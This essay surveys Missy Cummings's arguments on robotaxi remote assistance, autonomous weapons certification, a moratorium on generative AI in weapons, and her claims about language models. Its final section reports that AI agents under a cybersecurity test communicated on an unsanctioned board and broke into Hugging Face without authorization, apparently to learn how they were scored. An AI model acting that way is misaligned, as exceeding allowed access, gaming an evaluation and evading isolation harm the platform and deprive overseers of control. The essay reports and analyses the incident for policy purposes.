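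The problem came back when Waymo expanded to freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed, Fortune reported. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo could not use an update to correct that problem across its fleet until engineers found a fix.

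These events limit how far anyone can generalize from Waymo's safety record, though they don't invalidate it. The IIHS comparison covers city streets up to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways. A good record on those streets is weak evidence of how safe the cars are on roads with higher speeds and different closures.

### Stopped cars and the people who help them

Cummings's fifth lesson was that regulators have to consider the whole traffic system. When a self-driving car can't handle a situation, it stops, which usually protects the people inside but may block everyone else. In February 2023 a Waymo held up traffic on a San Francisco street because someone had not fully closed its back door. In another case, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the control room and trapped a driver among them. Robotaxis also drove into active fire scenes, and a firefighter once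 had to break a Cruise car's window to get the car out of the way. Cummings warned that the public might reject the technology if a stopped car kept someone from reaching a hospital in time.

Crash rates don't measure this kind of harm. If a car blocks an ambulance for ten minutes without hitting anything, its miles still count as crash-free in the company's record.

In December 2025 a power outage in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm, and that a surge of these requests caused delays. Cummings had studied this kind of queue with drones. Suppose one remote worker looks after 20 cars and needs 30 seconds for each request. Nobody waits long when the requests are spread over an hour, but if all 20 arrive together, the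 last car waits nine and a half minutes.

Cummings made the comparison with drones herself in a 2026 essay. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarizes the five problems she took from military control rooms:

- **Delay:** A Waymo remote worker told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow on the video feed. It had already turned red.
- **Confusing controls:** Drone operators trying to launch a missile had shut down the engine by mistake. Some companies now steer automated shuttle buses with video game controllers.
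- **Workload:** Remote staff get bored when little happens and have too much to do in an emergency.
- **Training:** No regulation sets qualifications for them. Waymo requires its staff in the Philippines to hold a driver's license there, and retrains them every six months.
- **Lost contact:** A drone can fly to a safe area or land by itself. The San Francisco outage suggested that robotaxis lack an equally good plan.

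Cummings wants Waymo's remote staff to work closer to the cars. That would shorten part of the delay, but the signal would still cross a cellphone network, which is sometimes unreliable.

Cummings calls self-driving cars a myth because, she argues, they all depend on remote workers who either interpret a scene for the car or drive it themselves. She concludes that any claim that AI drives better than humans is false. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, which still drives itself. NHTSA's crash database doesn't distinguish advice from remote driving, which makes her claim harder to check across companies.

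She has a point that if remote workers steer cars away from trouble, they share credit with the software for the low crash rate. But the rate counts every crash of the service, including any that remote workers cause, so a passenger can still use it to choose between a Waymo and a human driver.

Remote help also can't explain all of the cars' safety. A car going 25 miles per hour travels almost 6 meters in the half second a person needs to react, and any network delay adds to that distance. When a child runs into the road, the software has to brake by itself. Remote workers could matter more in slower situations, such as a blocked lane or a dark traffic light. To show how much, Waymo would have to publish how many times per mile its cars request help, and what they do when the answer is late or wrong.

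## Weapons, generative AI and claims of superintelligence, 2010–2026

Cummings has concentrated on what people should do before anyone launches a missile, because a missile in flight can't stop and wait for a remote worker the way a robotaxi can when it meets a situation it can't handle.

In her 2010 commentary, Cummings warned that drones had shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to authorizing an attack. Work that once took days or weeks now took minutes or hours, which left less time to reflect. Distance also makes people more willing to use deadly force, an effect she called a moral buffer. She also saw a possible benefit, because lawyers, politicians and commanders could now watch the same video and agree on what to do.

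### Meaningful human certification

By 2019, campaigners wanted to ban offensive weapons that operate without "meaningful human control". In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings objected that people disagreed about what the phrase meant. It might require a person to launch the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or to watch it until impact and abort the attack if necessary. She thought people were likely to make deadly mistakes in such jobs, and described two accidents.

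In 1994, American F-15 pilots over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. In 1999, the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away.

The helicopters were moving and unidentified, while the warehouse was a fixed target that planners had chosen in advance. Cummings argued that machines already do better than pilots against fixed targets. A Tomahawk missile can hit a mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, to within meters, without machine learning. To attack a moving target by itself, a weapon has to recognize what its camera shows, and she thought vision software was far too unreliable for that. She cited an experiment that tested an algorithm on school buses and fire trucks in unusual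 positions, such as lying on their sides. Such positions are common on a battlefield.

She proposed meaningful human certification, in which people approve the target and the weapon beforehand. It has two layers:

- **Strategic:** A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is lawful, and under what conditions.
- **Design:** The manufacturer and the armed forces prove in rigorous tests that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would, and that it resists hacking.

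Cummings also wanted to end US weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thought that if a weapon ever passed the design test for moving targets, armed forces would have a duty to use it.

The embassy bombing shows a limit of this proposal. Even a perfectly designed weapon would have destroyed the embassy, because people had approved the wrong coordinates. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen at the strategic layer, but says it is at least clear who is accountable.

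The design layer would also need a lot of testing. Suppose a weapon may choose the wrong target in no more than 1% of attacks. To be 95% confident of that, testers need about 300 attempts without a single error, because

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Those 300 attempts would cover one kind of target in one kind of setting. A weapon that passed in a forest might need another 300 in a desert, and perhaps all of them again after a software update.

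Her dispute with the campaigners is partly about what "meaningful human control" means. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?*, one early contributor to the debate took the phrase to mean a set of processes and rules rather than physical control. On that reading, certification would be a form of human control. The meaning of human control is also at issue in UN talks. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe growing support there for "context-appropriate human control and judgment", though India and Israel, among others, questioned whether this would apply during design, deployment and use alike.

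### The 2025 moratorium proposal

In her 2025 position paper, Cummings asked governments to prohibit the use of generative AI to control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers would have to build it into an agent, a system that takes actions toward a goal without human guidance. Her argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can predict when a generative model will hallucinate. She cites estimated rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. Giving a model documents to consult doesn't solve the problem, as one such system still had a rate of 27.6% when summarizing news.
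2. War is full of missing and misleading information, and hallucinations add to the uncertainty. If a drone labels a truck as a tank, the error may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but an armed drone could kill the driver.
3. People can't reliably catch these errors. Weapons act too fast, and a stream of false information overloads supervisors, which encourages automation bias.
4. Simulation alone can't expose every kind of failure. Companies discovered how common phantom braking was only by putting cars on real roads, and she considers it unacceptable to experiment on a battlefield in the same way.

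Her own experiments with drone supervisors support the third step well. The percentages in the first step are less useful, because a model's error rate on legal questions doesn't measure how often it would mistake a truck for a tank.

Cummings set two conditions for lifting the moratorium. Researchers in a well-funded national program must learn to predict when hallucinations are likely and how large the errors will be. They must also develop a science of testing and certifying neural networks, including physical test ranges where machines can safely face difficult conditions. She doesn't expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations, but thinks predicting them could be enough to manage them. For example, if shadows in tunnels caused false detections, engineers could fit brighter headlights.

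She illustrated the risk with a chart. The vertical axis shows safety-criticality, or how likely a system's failure is to badly hurt or kill people. The horizontal axis shows non-determinism, or how much a system's output varies when the input stays the same. Robot vacuum cleaners are at the bottom, since even one that moves at random can do little harm. Self-driving cars are near the top right, with generative AI in weapons just above them. She placed the systems by judgment, so the chart isn't evidence for her view.

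The paper discloses funding from the US Office of Naval Research. It also discloses that Cummings was advising the privacy and civil liberties committee of Palantir, a military software company, when the conference accepted the paper. A moratorium would do little to help Palantir sell generative AI for weapons, but Cummings's proposed research program could bring money to her own field.

About two months after presenting the moratorium, Cummings opposed outright bans on AI in weapons in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She argued that they are impractical because the AI used in a weapon may also run a smart home device or plan an airliner's route. She asked the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to write specific test protocols and share test ranges, partly because the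 US government had cut its own AI testing staff.

The two papers are consistent if generative AI stays out of weapon control until her conditions are met, while other AI has to pass certification. Her point about civilian uses doesn't undermine the moratorium, because a government can prohibit one use of a technology and allow the rest, as it does when it bans chlorine as a weapon but lets it be used to treat water.

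It is less clear which uses the moratorium would cover. Cummings wrote that generative AI isn't ready for weapons even as an assistive tool, which would presumably rule out a chatbot that recommends targets to an officer. She didn't say whether an officer could use one to summarize the intelligence reports used to choose targets.

### Other views on control and regulation

In a 2024 article in Foreign Affairs, Elbaum and Panter argued that AI weapons are already too complex and fast for people to supervise in combat. They wanted armed forces to build trust in their models in peacetime, then let the models operate without excessive intervention once fighting starts. Cummings called such statements "wildly optimistic" and grouped them with the rhetoric of pundits who have no technical background in AI. The grouping is unfair to Elbaum, a computer science professor who works on testing autonomous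 systems.

Her 2019 paper is also closer to their position than her criticism suggests. She too had called human control in combat illusory and wanted people to establish trust in a weapon before combat. She disagrees with them about whether anyone can do that yet for weapons that rely on machine learning. Cummings has the better argument about generative AI, since the tests she asks for do not exist.

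*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, raises a similar worry but reaches a different conclusion. It says automation bias is worst, and AI most fragile, in the same conditions that make autonomy attractive. It still calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. Such a law would keep someone responsible, but by Cummings's reasoning that person may approve whatever the machine recommends.

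Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would regulate weapons by how they behave. A system would need extra oversight if it meets both of these criteria:

- It can't work without machine learning, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
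- It helps to choose targets or apply force, even if it only advises a person.

Unlike the moratorium, this definition covers a drone that recognizes tanks with ordinary computer vision. It also clearly covers the advisory chatbot, because it includes advice on lethal force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to ban AI that decides on nuclear launches and "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. For other systems, they propose international testing standards, much as Cummings does. Their criteria would last longer than hers, because they would still cover a new kind of model with the same faults. Her rule is easier to enforce at first, because an inspector only has to check whether a weapon's controls contain a generative model.

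### How armed forces use language models

US forces already use generative AI widely, though mostly for work other than firing weapons, as far as public reports show. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The OpenAI product is approved for unclassified work (Tucker (2026), *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Classified systems also use language models, and by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

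Maven is closer to combat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among deployed systems for command, targeting and combining reports. More than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That figure covers every user, so we can't infer from it how many rely on a language model to choose targets. Cummings wrote in 2025 that there was no public data on generative AI in weapons, and in 2026 that most AI in weapons still followed fixed rules.

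### Are neural networks random?

Cummings wrote that neural networks are non-deterministic, so the same input gives a different output every time. This is wrong in general. A trained network is a fixed series of calculations, and a computer that performs them in exactly the same way on the same input gets the same result, so any variation comes from other sources.

One is sampling. A language model calculates a score *z* for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one at random:

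p(word i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature setting. Suppose a model labeling a vehicle gives "truck" a score of 2 and "tank" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it answers "truck" 73% of the time and "tank" 27% of the time, so two runs disagree in about 39% of cases. At 0.5, it answers "truck" 88% of the time. Developers can also switch sampling off, so that the model always picks the word with the highest score.

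Small differences may remain because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results for the sum of 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Chips that run AI split long sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests they are handling. When two words have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one scores higher, and every later word may then differ. Engineers can fix the order of the sums, but this usually makes the computation slower.

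Neither effect explains why a self-driving car brakes at a shadow. The car's network can be fully deterministic and still react very differently to two almost identical pictures. Cummings noted in IEEE Spectrum that chatbots are sensitive in the same way, since changing the order of words in a prompt can alter the reply.

For a weapon, sensitivity is a bigger problem than randomness. If "tank" has the higher score for a picture of a truck, removing the randomness makes the weapon misidentify the truck every time. A random process can also be predictable overall, like the vacuum cleaner in her example, which wanders randomly but eventually cleans the whole floor. Her chart would be more useful if its horizontal axis measured how well engineers can predict a system's errors. Generative AI in weapons would probably stay in the same corner, because nobody can predict its errors well.

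### Her claims about language models

Cummings bases her claim that language models can't reason mostly on tests of GPT-4. In one study, it made successful plans in about 12% of attempts. In another, it planned routes on a grid correctly 10.3% of the time, or 14.7% when researchers had it visualize the grid. In her 2026 paper, she also says GPT-4 reaches at best 53% on spatial reasoning, but the study she cites tested image generators such as DALL-E, as she correctly said in her 2025 paper.

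In February 2026, Cummings also wrote that generative AI cannot reliably complete mathematical problems. Results that year made this claim outdated. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. A computer checked every step, and the community that maintains the checking software certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and the model got 49 right.

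These results refute the claim that such models can't do mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about weapons. A proof checker rejects false steps, so a model can make mistakes and try again until the proof is complete. An officer has no such checker for the statement that a building is empty. The physics problems were also well defined, unlike a decision about a baby milk factory that may be making weapons. One error in 50 questions is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

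A test of easier questions supports her more. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants. Small error rates add up over repeated tries. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

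Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. That matters for weapons, which often have to identify targets from images. The exam may exaggerate the weakness, because its questions were based on ones that some model had already answered wrongly, and it didn't test models on military images. Still, later evidence supports her claim that these models are unreliable much better than her claim that they cannot reason.

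### Hype, pauses and existential risk

Cummings thinks both AI companies and people who fear AI exaggerate what it can do. In her 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, she called it irresponsible to demand a ban or even a pause on AI. She complained that the debate was dominated by an industry with a conflict of interest and by "Chicken Littles" who claimed machines could already outsmart people. She proposed giving government its own experts through better pay, scholarships and places for officials in university laboratories. The moratorium she later proposed is compatible with her opposition to a pause, since it would stop one use of generative AI and leave research alone.

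By late 2026, her joke about machines outsmarting people was out of date in mathematics, where AI was settling questions that experts had failed to settle for generations. That doesn't make AI better than people at everything, and it is weak evidence about AI's judgment in war.

In the Geneva paper, Cummings dismissed the "wailing and gnashing of teeth" over existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity. She argued that such fears presume AI works as intended and can reach general intelligence or superintelligence. But many people who worry about existential risk fear that AI will not work as intended, and that a system good at planning and acting could pursue something its developers did not want.

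An incident in July 2026 had some of these features. During a cybersecurity test, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorization. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

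The break-in is weak evidence that AI could destroy humanity, since the agents were being tested on hacking and seem to have broken in to get information about their scores. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced AI are different problems. That is true of a missile that can only recognize ships, but the problems overlap if someone puts an agent built on a language model in charge of weapons, which Cummings wants to prohibit.

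The incident therefore supports her moratorium for a reason she did not give in 2025. It also shows a gap in her conditions for lifting the moratorium, which focus on errors. An agent could identify every target correctly and still attack one that nobody had authorized, so certification would also have to test whether the agent stays within its orders.
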